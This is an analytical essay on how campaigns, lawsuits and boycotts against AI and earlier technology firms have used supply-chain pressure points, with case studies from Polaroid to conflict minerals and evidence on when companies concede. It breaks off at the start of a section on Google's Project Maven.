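# Does pressure on AI supply chains change what developers do? Campaigns, lawsuits and boycotts, 1970–2026

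## What a pressure point is and how to tell whether pressure worked

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) depend on outsiders for almost everything they use. They buy chips and electricity, build or rent data centres, hire researchers who could work elsewhere, and train their systems on text and images that other people made. They also need permission from governments and courts, and get part of their income from users. Each of these is a possible pressure point, meaning an input or permission that a developer needs and that someone else can withhold, delay or make more expensive. Employees, residents, authors, customers and governments have all tried to use pressure points to win a concession, which is a change in the company's conduct that at least partly meets their demand.

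How much such an attempt achieved depends on the size of the concession and how easily the developer could avoid the pressure. A company that moves a planned data centre to the next county satisfies the first county, but not people who wanted fewer data centres.

### The supply chain, from chipmaking machines to paying users

AI models run on compute, the industry's word for processing capacity, which depends on a long chain of factories. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) traces the chain behind ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, from mines to scrapped hardware. The percentages here come from *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), which compiles market shares for the technical steps as of July 2026.

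| Input | Who can withhold it | How few they are |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | ASML, a Dutch company | One maker |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Chiefly TSMC, a Taiwanese company | 92% made in Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit | TSMC | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three makers |
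| AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models | Nvidia, which designs them | About 86% |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% between them |
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators, regulators | Usually one utility in any one place |
| Sites and building permits | Landowners, local governments | Thousands |
| Leading researchers | The researchers themselves | A handful at the very top |
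| Data labelling | Contract workers, many in low-wage countries | Very many |
| Text, images and video for training | Authors, publishers, websites | Very many |
| Legal permission | Governments and courts | One set in each country |
| Revenue | Users and business customers | Very many |

A sole supplier can also take years to replace. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and it needed decades to develop them. Nikon and Canon, which once dominated chip printing, never managed to develop one, as Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association points out in The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026). TrendForce (2025), relaying a Reuters report, described a Chinese prototype EUV machine that engineers had finished in early 2025 with parts from older ASML machines. It had not yet produced a working chip. The official target was 2028, but 2030 looked more realistic. ASML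 has a pressure point of its own, since only the German firm Zeiss can supply some of its mirrors, according to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

Chipmaking and packaging are somewhat easier to replace, though not quickly. TSMC could not meet demand for either in 2026, and Chen (2026) reported in July that the overflow was going to other chip factories and packaging firms (*TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*). Tom's Hardware reported that packaging equipment alone took up to eight months to arrive (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Some substitutes also depend on TSMC. Amazon designs its own accelerators, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia, but Chen (2026) reported in September that Amazon's chip unit was getting more of TSMC's scarce capacity to make them (*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).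 A developer that rents all its chips depends on its cloud provider, and access to the cloud can be a bottleneck separate from chip ownership (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026).

With electricity, the delay comes from approvals and construction. Akimitsu puts the typical wait to connect a new American power plant to the grid at about five years, and the time to build new transmission lines at four to eight. A refused building permit causes a much shorter delay if another town already wants the project.

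The human inputs differ just as widely. Muldoon and colleagues report that companies offer top researchers packages above $1 million. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to resign, and Altman came back. The Kenyan workers who labelled harmful text for OpenAI through a contractor earned less than $2 an hour. Many data labellers are on short contracts, and they have had far more trouble winning their demands. No single user matters much, and one who leaves can find a rival service the same day. On OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many different models, the largest provider had only 19% of usage in July 2026.

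Raising an input's price usually has much less effect than cutting off its supply. Akimitsu explains that a price rise increases a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Suppose gallium, a metal that some chips need, made up a thousandth of a chip's cost (an invented figure). Doubling the gallium price would then add about 0.1% to the cost of the chip, while a chipmaker with no gallium would have to stop production.

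The inputs that are hardest to replace mostly belong to a few companies that profit from selling them, and governments can forbid the sale. Residents, data labellers, authors and customers tend to hold inputs that a developer can more easily find elsewhere. The main exception is researchers with scarce skills, who are hard to replace.

### Why a target gives way

Much research on protest concentrates on the protesters. Joseph Luders, a political scientist at Yeshiva University, looked instead at the people they were trying to move, and took the American civil rights movement as the case. Luders (2010), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*, argues that the relative size of two costs generally predicts how a target responds. Disruption cost is what the target loses while the pressure lasts. Concession cost is what it expects to lose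 by giving way, and the precedent it sets for the next group with a demand belongs in that sum. Since either cost can be low or high, there are four typical responses, which Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, lay out as a grid:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformers follow local custom | Resisters refuse |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodators concede | Vacillators switch between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

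Segregated lunch counters in the American South show how a target can move from one category to another. National chains at first deferred to local custom. They began to encourage change only when it became clear that the losses from sit-ins and boycotts would continue, according to Fortune's *From black to transgender rights* (2016). At most businesses that desegregated, white customers objected much less than the owners had feared. Targets act on estimates of both costs, and those estimates can be badly wrong. Luders (2010), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, adds that few white southerners gained much from segregated lunch counters, which made the institution weaker than opinion polls suggested.

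Concession cost also depends on what competitors do. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) recounts that in Austin, Texas, the managers of two national chains, Woolworths and Kress, would not desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them. The managers were afraid to concede alone, though conceding together would have cost them little. An AI developer that agrees to slow down while its rivals carry on faces the same problem more acutely.

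Turner and De Fazio tested the scheme against events in Northern Ireland in 1968, where the government of Terence O'Neill faced civil rights marches, a possible loyalist backlash, and threats from London to cut its funding or impose reform. Both costs were high, and the government vacillated, as the scheme predicts. It banned most marches in Derry for a month, then announced a reform plan that covered housing and complaints but left out the central demand, equal votes in local elections. Because the costs differed from demand to demand, the same government could give way on one and hold out on another.

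William Craig, the minister of home affairs, was an exception and kept resisting even when he lost his post for it. Turner and De Fazio conclude that ideology can override the calculation, though they concede that Craig's later career as a hardline leader allows a more self-interested explanation. This matters for AI because some founders describe their work as a mission and may value building the next model beyond its financial return.

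### A rule of thumb

Luders's two costs can be turned into a rough formula. It is a simplification, not a law and not Luders's own. A firm gives way when

D × T × (1 − s) > C

Here D is the loss per day, T is the number of days the firm expects the pressure to last, s is the share of the loss it avoids by substitution, and C is the cost of conceding. Substitution means replacing the withheld input by using another supplier, place, worker or method.

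In an invented example, residents hold up a data centre, and the delay costs the developer $1 million a day. The developer expects the delay to last 200 days but can move 80% of the work to other sites, so s is 0.8. The remaining loss is $1 million × 200 × 0.2, or $40 million. That is enough to win a $30 million community fund, but nowhere near enough to make the developer abandon a $5 billion project, if giving it up would cost the full $5 billion. At a remaining loss of $200,000 a day, the residents would have to hold up the project for 25,000 days, about 68 years, to reach that amount, or nearly 14 years if the developer couldn't move any of the work.

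Small changes in s can change the outcome. If the developer could move 90% of the work instead of 80%, the remaining loss would fall to $20 million and the residents would not get their fund either. The value of s also rises as a firm under pressure finds replacements, which reduces its loss per day. Replacement times therefore matter a lot, because a missing EUV machine keeps s near zero for years, whereas a lost site may not.

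The formula treats a concession as all or nothing, but real firms avoid that choice if they can and look for the cheapest offer that will end the pressure.

### Five levels of concession

A payment to a town and a halt to the training of a new model are both concessions, but they are hardly the same achievement. It helps to sort concessions by how close they come to what a developer builds. With a typical example of each, the levels are:

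1. **Payment.** A developer pays publishers for text that it used to take without asking.
2. **Siting or process.** It moves a data centre, or changes how the building gets its water.
3. **Product safeguards.** It adds parental controls to a chatbot.
4. **Terms on who may use the system and for what.** It refuses to let an army use its model to select targets.
5. **Whether or how fast stronger models are built.** It postpones a training run until outsiders have tested the previous model.

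A large legal settlement, at level 1, can cost far more than a safeguard at level 3, so the levels are not strictly in order of price. But a company can usually go on as before after paying a settlement, which it cannot do after conceding at level 5. For a frontier developer, one that trains the most capable models, level 5 affects the core business, so the concession cost is normally highest there.

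### When the activity moves elsewhere

Displacement means that the contested activity continues at another place or company. Wal-Mart is a well-measured example. *Trouble in Store* (Ingram, Yue and Rao, 2010) found that Wal-Mart proposed 1,599 new stores between 1998 and 2005, met protests over 563 of them, and did not open 65% of the stores that were protested. Small groups of residents thus appear to have usually stopped the world's largest retailer from opening a store they opposed.

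Ingram and colleagues attribute this to the low cost of withdrawing. A proposal, with its traffic, noise and environmental studies, cost around $150,000, while a store required an investment of more than $10 million. Wal-Mart could not predict which towns would resist, so it made many proposals, treated a protest as a warning, and tried elsewhere. It was more likely to persist where the store promised to be especially profitable. The residents kept a store out of their town, but judging whether protests stopped Wal-Mart from growing would also require counting the stores it opened in other towns.

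Displacement to another company is harder to see. If one developer drops a military contract and a competitor takes it, the first developer has made a level 4 concession, but the army still gets its system.

### Cause or coincidence

A concession that follows a campaign may have other causes. Companies often plan a change long before they announce it, so a safeguard that appears a week after a protest may have been in development for a year. Several pressures can also coincide. A data centre project might fail while residents are suing, the grid connection is years away and the lender is getting nervous, and each opponent can then claim credit.

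Trackers of successful campaigns add a third difficulty, because they leave out the failures and also the projects that would have died anyway. The Wal-Mart figures show how much this can matter. A list of victories would hold about 366 stores. But the totals imply that Wal-Mart also failed to open nearly a fifth of the stores that nobody protested against. Had the contested stores failed at that same rate, about 105 of the 366 would never have opened in any case. The protests still seem to have made a large difference, just a smaller one than the list suggests. (The two groups of towns were not identical, so this is only a rough correction.)

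Biggs and Andrews ran a better test. They compared 334 southern cities, 66 of which had sit-ins at segregated businesses between February and mid-April 1960. That period ended before any of the cities had desegregated its lunch counters, so the protests came first. They also controlled for factors that might explain both protest and desegregation, including the strength of local civil rights organisations, the segregationist vote and the incomes of Black residents. A sit-in still roughly quintupled the odds of desegregation, which would raise a 10% chance to about 36%. The effect remained when they compared cities only with others in the same state.

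Protest in one city also raised the odds in nearby cities, some of which had little or no protest of their own. Business owners there may have acted to prevent trouble. So simply comparing places with and without a campaign can understate the effect of pressure as well as overstate it.

There are enough data centre projects for comparisons of this kind but too few frontier developers, so most of the evidence about developers has to come from documents and timing. Turner and De Fazio could read the minutes in which O'Neill's ministers, two days before announcing their reforms, discussed the threat from London. The nearest equivalents for a company are internal emails disclosed in court, board papers, and dated plans that show what it intended before the pressure began. It also helps to know whether rivals that faced no pressure made the same change, whether its terms closely match the demand,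 and whether the company reversed it once the pressure stopped.

Public statements from either side are weaker evidence. Campaigners need victories to keep their supporters, and a company that fears setting a precedent has good reason to present a concession as something it had always planned.

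## Campaigns against technology and science firms before AI, 1970–2017

Campaigners had tried most of today's pressure points on technology and research companies long before they targeted AI developers. Five of their campaigns are old enough to have clear results, including promises that companies broke and damage that campaigners had not expected. Research on several hundred boycotts and protests helps show how typical these five were.

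### Polaroid and the South African passbooks

In October 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at the camera company Polaroid in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ken Williams, a photographer there, came across a sample identity card for South Africa's Department of Mines. Polaroid's instant-photo system could produce such cards within minutes. Under apartheid, Black South Africans had to carry photo passbooks, which the police used to control where they lived and worked. Hunter and Williams founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. They called for a boycott of Polaroid's products and demanded that the company leave South Africa, condemn apartheid publicly and give its profits from the country to liberation movements.

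The movement stayed small, and Polaroid never ran short of staff. South Africa accounted for only a tiny share of Polaroid's sales. But the company prided itself on being a progressive employer, and its own Black employees were accusing it of serving apartheid. Within weeks it said it would stop selling to the South African government for use in the passbooks. In January 1971 it took out newspaper advertisements to announce an "experiment" in which it would keep selling to the public, its distributor Frank & Hirsch would pay and train Black workers better, and Polaroid would give money for Black education. Williams had resigned by then, and Polaroid fired Hunter in February.

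On paper this was a level 4 concession, since it ruled out a customer and a use. In November 1977, however, The Boston Globe reported that Frank & Hirsch had secretly kept selling film to the government. A former employee of the distributor had copied a delivery note. Polaroid broke with Frank & Hirsch and left South Africa, as the workers had demanded seven years earlier. The boycott didn't directly cause the departure, but the sales would hardly have been a scandal without the 1971 promise. Officials could still use photographs from other cameras in passbooks, and South Africa kept its pass laws until 1986.

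### Greenpeace, Apple's materials and Facebook's coal

In August 2006 the environmental group Greenpeace ranked Apple near the bottom of a list of electronics makers. The next month it started a campaign called Green My Apple to get the company to take back old products worldwide and stop using PVC plastic and brominated flame retardants, which can release toxic substances when people burn discarded electronics. Greenpeace could not cut off anything Apple needed, so it put pressure on the brand by addressing Apple's customers as fans who wanted to be proud of the company.

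On 2 May 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published an open letter, *A Greener Apple*, which promised to phase out both materials by the end of 2008. Apple largely met that deadline, though some power cables took longer. It is hard to say how much of this Greenpeace caused. Jobs presented the phase-out as an existing plan that Apple had kept quiet about. Shareholders had filed proposals about it for that month's annual meeting. European law had also banned some brominated flame retardants from new electronics in July 2006, so manufacturers were redesigning their products anyway. The campaign's main effect was probably to get Apple to publish a deadline, which outsiders could then hold it to.

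Greenpeace turned to campaigning about electricity use after Facebook announced its first purpose-built data centre in January 2010. The site was in Prineville, Oregon, where the local utility relied mainly on coal. Greenpeace asked Facebook to give up coal power and gathered about 700,000 supporters, many of them on Facebook. In December 2011 the two published a joint statement. Facebook adopted a preference for clean energy when choosing sites and a long-term goal of running on renewables, and Greenpeace ended its campaign.

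This was a level 2 concession that mostly concerned future buildings. The Prineville data centre stayed open and grew. Facebook had already picked Luleå in northern Sweden for its next large data centre, but it might have chosen Luleå on cost alone, because the area has cheap hydropower and cold air for cooling. Greenpeace couldn't delay construction in Oregon, but residents who fight data centres today can often hold up a permit.

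### Apple and the Foxconn factories

Apple came under pressure again over conditions at Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that assembled its products and employed hundreds of thousands of people in China. At least 14 of them died by suicide in 2010, and in May 2011 an explosion killed four people at a plant in Chengdu that made iPads. Labour groups wanted shorter hours, better pay and safer factories. Few consumers had heard of Foxconn, but it depended on Apple's orders, so the campaigners pressed Apple as a secondary target.

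American press coverage intensified in January 2012, and in February campaigners delivered about 250,000 petition signatures to Apple stores. Apple arranged for the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group partly funded by its member companies, to inspect three Foxconn factories. The petition was at most part of the reason for this response, because Apple had joined the association on 13 January, before the petition began.

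The association surveyed more than 35,000 workers and reported in March that many had worked over 60 hours a week in busy periods and exceeded China's legal limit of 36 hours of overtime a month. Foxconn promised to meet the legal limit by July 2013 without cutting pay. When inspectors checked again late that year, working weeks were shorter, but many workers still exceeded the limit. Foxconn's wages had risen, but Chinese minimum wages had also risen, and coastal factories were short of labour. Foxconn was also moving production inland, where workers cost less.

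Lost sales had little to do with Apple's decision. In late January 2012, during the bad publicity, it reported record quarterly revenue of $46.3 billion. In March, the radio programme This American Life retracted an episode about Foxconn because the performer Mike Daisey had made up some of the encounters in it. Foxconn still made its promise about two weeks later, in response to inspections that did not rely on Daisey.

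### Conflict minerals and section 1502

Electronics contain tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo paid for their wars partly by taxing or controlling mines that produced these minerals. Two advocacy groups, the Enough Project and Global Witness, wanted electronics companies to find out whether their suppliers bought from such mines. In July 2010 the US Congress wrote that demand into law in section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. To keep their access to American investors, companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, must disclose whether these minerals in their products came from Congo or a neighbouring country, and how they checked.

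Section 1502 let companies keep buying Congolese minerals, but the easiest way to avoid awkward disclosures was to buy elsewhere, which was not difficult for tin and tantalum. Congolese miners, who mostly dug by hand, had much more trouble finding another income. In September 2010 Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, also suspended mining in three eastern provinces for six months. In April 2011, soon after the suspension ended, many smelters outside Congo began refusing untraceable minerals.

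Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, used household surveys in which mothers reported their children's births and deaths. They compared the change in infant mortality after the law in villages near tin, tantalum and tungsten mines with the change in other villages over the same period. This comparison excludes the effects of anything that affected all the villages equally. They estimated that the law raised the probability of infant death near the mines by at least 143%, which would turn 60 deaths per 1,000 births into about 146. Mothers near the mines also seemed to use less health care for their infants, as one would expect if families had lost income.

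Violence seems to have increased as well. Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, found that looting of civilians increased after the law and that fighting shifted towards gold mines, which escaped most of the restrictions. An armed group that taxes a mine has some reason to let people there work in peace, but loses that reason when the mine stops making money. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt (2018), in *More Legislation, More Violence?*, followed events for several more years and estimated that the law raised the incidence of battles by 44%, looting by 51% and riots by 28% in a territory with the average number of affected mines.

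Defenders of the law blamed much of the harm on Kabila's suspension of mining, which Congress had not ordered. The objection is fair, because the two measures hit the same places within months of each other and the comparisons can't fully separate their effects. But the suspension is a weaker explanation for violence that continued years after mining became legal again. The Enough Project also argued in 2014 that the law was working, because surveyors had found 67% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines they visited free of armed groups. But the Congolese army and United Nations troops had defeated a major rebel force, M23, in the meantime, and many gold mines still had armed men. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported no evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo.

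The law changed how companies behaved. More than 1,300 companies filed reports in 2014, the first year, and that January the chipmaker Intel announced processors free of conflict minerals. On balance, the evidence suggests that for several years the law harmed the people the campaign meant to protect. Political support for the law did not last, and in April 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the more demanding checks.

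### Huntingdon's banks, insurers and stock listing

Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. In 1997 a television documentary showed its staff mistreating dogs, and two years later activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty to close the company. Meeting that demand would have ended Huntingdon, so instead of trying to persuade it, the campaign pressed the businesses it relied on, including banks, insurers, stockbrokers and customers.

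A secondary target such as a bank lost only one modest client by dropping Huntingdon, but could face years of trouble by keeping it. Royal Bank of Scotland withdrew from a loan of more than £20 million in early 2001. Stephens, an American investment bank, refinanced the company but left the following year. Brokers stopped trading the shares, and Huntingdon moved its stock listing to the United States under a new parent company. The New York Stock Exchange postponed the parent company's admission in September 2005, on the day trading was due to begin, and an electronic exchange in the same group admitted it only at the end of 2006.

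By then Huntingdon could find almost no firms to replace the suppliers it had lost, and the British government provided some services itself. When no commercial bank would take Huntingdon as a client in 2001, the Bank of England opened an account for it. After its insurance broker withdrew, the Department of Trade and Industry provided cover. British law requires employers to insure against claims from staff, so Huntingdon could not have stayed open without a policy. Ministers regarded animal research as important to the drug industry and did not want a campaign to decide which legal companies could operate.

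Some campaigners committed serious crimes. In 2006 an American jury convicted six of them and the organisation's US branch, and the six received sentences of one to six years. In January 2009 a British court sent seven others to prison for between four and 11 years for their part in a blackmail conspiracy. Both countries also passed new laws. A British act of 2005 made it an offence to intimidate people connected with animal research, or to use crime to break up the business relationships of animal research organisations. The American Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 extended existing protection to companies that deal with animal research firms, including the campaign's secondary targets.

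The crimes make it hard to say how much lawful pressure achieved, since a bank may have left out of fear rather than concern for its reputation. The campaign failed in its main aim of closing Huntingdon, which merged into a larger research company, Envigo, in 2015. Later campaigners faced stricter laws. Secondary pressure came closer to shutting down a company here than in the other four cases, but it worked only as long as nobody was willing and able to replace what the targets withdrew.

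### How often companies concede

These five cases are well known, and famous cases are a poor guide to what campaigns usually achieve. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University, studied why some companies give in to boycotts. He collected boycotts of publicly traded American companies that five national newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 companies, 53 gave in (37%), according to a university summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

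Other accounts give lower rates. King's profile at the Scholars Strategy Network gives the same paper's rate as 25%, which doesn't match 53 of 144. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) also gives about 25%, for 133 boycotts in the same years. Part of the discrepancy may come from some sources counting companies and others counting boycotts, since some boycotts had several targets. In later work with Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Sarah Soule, described in Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015), King found that about 22% of 210 boycotts between 1993 and 2009 ended in a concession. A range of roughly a fifth to a third is safer than any single figure.

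King's definition of a concession was also lenient. A company had to publicly acknowledge the boycotters' concerns and promise to meet their demands, but it did not have to keep the promise, so Foxconn's pledge on overtime would count as a full success. Nor did the definition distinguish large concessions from small ones. In 2001 Toyota withdrew an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had called racist, and said it would spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. Both steps would have cost Toyota little compared with giving up a product.

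These rates also do not show how many companies would have made the same change without a boycott. Estimating that would require a comparison group, such as the unprotested stores in the Wal-Mart data.

### Reputation and lost sales

In a 2008 analysis, King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of press coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. Earlier falls in sales made no statistically significant difference. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation, but the sales result alone doesn't establish this, because an earlier fall in sales isn't the same as sales lost to the boycott.

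Shopping data give more direct support. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, King said that people who believed they had joined a boycott bought no differently from people who did not support it. Many boycotters were never customers, as in King's example, quoted in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), of animal rights activists boycotting the fried chicken chain KFC.

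Some boycotts cost companies a lot of money. Researchers used supermarket scanner data from four American cities to estimate that French wine companies may have lost $112 million in sales during a US boycott, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Would Boycotting BP Do Any Good?*. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, cites a 4.7% fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and $50 million that the clothing maker Fruit of the Loom lost in a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. French wine and T-shirts are unusually easy to avoid because shoppers can find a substitute on the next shelf.

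The sit-ins of 1960 also hurt sales. A Woolworth's manager in Greensboro, North Carolina, estimated that they cost the store $200,000, and its profits that year fell by half. Variety stores were vulnerable because they wanted Black shoppers but refused to seat them for lunch, which helps explain why lunch counters desegregated first. Biggs and Andrews report that by May 1963, 204 southern cities had at least one desegregated lunch counter, compared with 163 for hotels or motels, 141 for restaurants and 109 for theatres. At the end of 1961, lunch counters had desegregated in only 90 of the 334 cities in their study.

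### What happens to the share price

Investors can react to a boycott even if shoppers do not. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, measured that reaction for 177 boycott targets with a method from finance called an event study. The share price on the day of a boycott announcement can't be compared simply with the day before, because the whole market may have moved. King therefore calculated an abnormal return:

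abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

R is the share's actual return that day and M is the market's. King estimated a and b, which describe how the share normally moves with the market, from the preceding 239 trading days. In an invented example, a is 0 and b is 1.2, so the share should gain 1.2% when the market gains 1%. If the share gains only 0.7%, its abnormal return is −0.5%.

Over the day of the announcement and the day after, targets lost an average of 0.46% of their market value, or $46 million for a company worth $10 billion. The losses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, so the shares of many boycotted companies must have done better than expected. The size of the group behind the boycott, public demonstrations and celebrity support made no detectable difference to the initial loss. Large companies lost more. Companies that ranked high on *Fortune* magazine's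 list of admired firms, or had plenty of spare cash, lost less.

The boycotters had more influence over whether coverage continued. Large organisations attracted further coverage at more than ten times the rate of informal groups, and demonstrations and celebrities also helped. A strong reputation was a disadvantage at this stage, because boycotts of the most admired companies received 4.4 times as much further coverage as boycotts of unranked ones. When another article appeared, the share price fell by an extra 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for each earlier article. The press release described this as a loss of nearly 1% for each day of coverage, but in King's model the first follow-up article did no damage on average. The damage built up only if coverage continued, and the average target received just 0.6 further articles in six months.

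In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition, an advocacy group with more than a million members, boycotted Disney over its record of hiring Latino executives. Local politicians joined in and national newspapers kept reporting the story. Disney's sales remained strong, but its shares fell 3.48% below their expected level, and it eventually promoted eight Latinos to senior posts. By contrast, when a small organisation of parents of murdered children boycotted the fashion company Benetton in 2000, after it had used prisoners on death row in its advertisements, the group could not keep newspapers interested.

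King also tested whether the fall in share price made companies concede. It appeared to at first, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once King added the number of newspaper articles to the model. Publicity therefore predicts concessions better than investors' losses do. Executives may dislike bad press for its own sake, or they may worry about staff, regulators and politicians. McDonnell and Werner (2015), in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, found that boycotted companies gave less money to political campaigns and that politicians returned a larger share of it, which suggests that a damaged reputation can also weaken a company's influence over the rules it works under.

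Street protests had similar effects. Across 342 protests against listed American companies between 1962 and 1990, share prices fell an average of about 1% below their expected level over 26 trading days, starting 20 days before the protest. The average loss was 0.4% when protests that had another major event in the same period, such as a merger or an earnings report, were excluded. Labour protests lowered share prices by about 4 percentage points more than other protests did, and consumer protests by about 5.5 points more. The number of protesters made no clear difference. Biggs and Andrews point out that such research shows that protests cost companies money, but not that they cost enough to make companies concede.

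Investors may also have become less responsive to boycotts. Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers* describes a follow-up study of boycotts that began online between 2004 and 2008, in which share prices generally did not fall. By 2017 King was wondering whether companies should wait for boycotts to pass, since so many were competing for attention and each might be out of the news in a day.

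### Good works instead of concessions

A company that mainly fears for its reputation can try to repair it without meeting a campaign's demand. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and counted the targets' public claims about charity, the environment and other good works. The number of claims rose significantly after a boycott began, and it rose more when the boycott received more press, when the company had a better reputation, and when the company already made such claims regularly. But companies with both a high reputation and a long record of good works were less likely to respond at all, apparently because they felt safe.

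A company can make a claim of this kind without mentioning the complaint. If it apologises or makes a concession, it admits that the boycotters have a point, whereas donating to a school draws attention elsewhere. Burger King addressed the complaint more directly in 1990, when a Christian group boycotted it for sponsoring television programmes with sex and violence. After two months it bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". In the formula from the previous section, good publicity lowers D, the daily loss, without changing the disputed practice.

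Token responses to activists sometimes lead to larger changes. McDonnell, King and Soule followed 300 large companies and found that the ones activists targeted most were the most likely to set up a social responsibility committee or publish a report on the subject. Companies often hired former activists to write these reports because they needed staff who understood the subject. Nike denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories for years, then adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and later became one of the companies most open to activists. Between 1993 and 2009, the share of companies with a social responsibility committee rose from about 13% to 28%. Management fashion probably explains part of that rise, and setting up a committee changes only a company's processes.

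Publicity alone is often not enough for a larger change. In *Social Protest and Corporate Change*, Dixon, Martin and Nau (2016) compared wide-ranging campaigns against American companies in the 1990s and early 2000s to find which combinations of conditions went with success. Extensive protest against highly visible companies helped when combined with either supportive government action or heavy media scrutiny. They also found several other combinations that went with success, and several that went with outcomes favorable to the company. Apple was highly visible, which may be one reason Greenpeace got it to set a public deadline without calling for a boycott.

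### Campaigns that the newspapers missed

Almost all of these figures depend on newspaper coverage. King included a boycott only if at least one of five national papers had reported it, and few campaigns receive such coverage. The six largest American newspapers mentioned 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007, or about 12 a year, according to UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017).

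This kind of selection can greatly exaggerate how often boycotts succeed. Suppose that activists call 1,000 boycotts and newspapers report 130 of them (invented figures). If 25% of the reported boycotts succeed (about 33) and only 2% of the other 870 do (about 17), the true success rate is 5%, but a researcher who relies on newspapers will find 25%. The sample also omits companies that give in privately to avoid a public boycott, which biases the estimate downward.

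The effect of publicity is harder to judge. King argues that the sample understates it by leaving out boycotts that received no coverage. That is plausible, but newspapers may also return to a story because they expect the company to give in, which would make publicity look more powerful than it is. King checked whether the choice of target distorted the results by comparing boycotted companies with the 500 largest in the country, and found little change, but that check can't account for boycotts that no newspaper reported.

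Biggs and Andrews had other records of the sit-ins, so they could measure how many cities newspaper coverage missed. The New York Times missed 32 of the 66 cities that had sit-ins before mid-April 1960. If they had relied on that newspaper, they would have counted those 32 cities as places without protest. Because sit-ins made desegregation more likely, this error would have inflated the rate of desegregation in cities without protest and made the sit-ins look less effective than they were.

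## Employees of AI companies, 2018–2026

Polaroid could fire Caroline Hunter without reducing its camera production. Some employees of AI companies are in a stronger position because only a few people have led the training of a very large model, and much of what they know is unwritten.

### Why researchers are hard to replace, and what weakens their hold

AI companies pay heavily for researchers and sometimes pay to rehire those who left. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired three researchers from Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Two of them had co-founded the start-up, according to Fortune (2026).

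A threat to resign works only if the company believes it, and it is harder to believe when resigning means giving up valuable shares. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that arrive over several years, and people who leave early usually forfeit the rest. A hypothetical researcher still waiting for shares worth $3 million would lose them by resigning alone, while the company would lose only one researcher. But if a rival offers to match the shares, the researcher can resign without losing money, and if it makes the same offer to everyone, the company could lose the whole team.

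Employees who own shares also have a reason not to want a campaign that slows the company's growth. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, names stock options and good pay as reasons unions are rare in technology. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% in other jobs.

Layoffs weaken employees more directly, because people who are asking to keep their jobs can't easily threaten to leave them. In July 2026, after Meta had sent layoff notices to 8,000 people, union leaders brought Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026).

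Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This makes employees easier to replace, which raises s in the formula from the first section. s probably rises much faster for ordinary programmers than for the few people who decide what to train next.

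### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In September 2017 Google signed a contract for Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Most employees learned of it in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that by April about 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, had signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, and that about a dozen later resigned. The signatories asked Google to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also warned that Maven would hurt Google's ability to compete for talent, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

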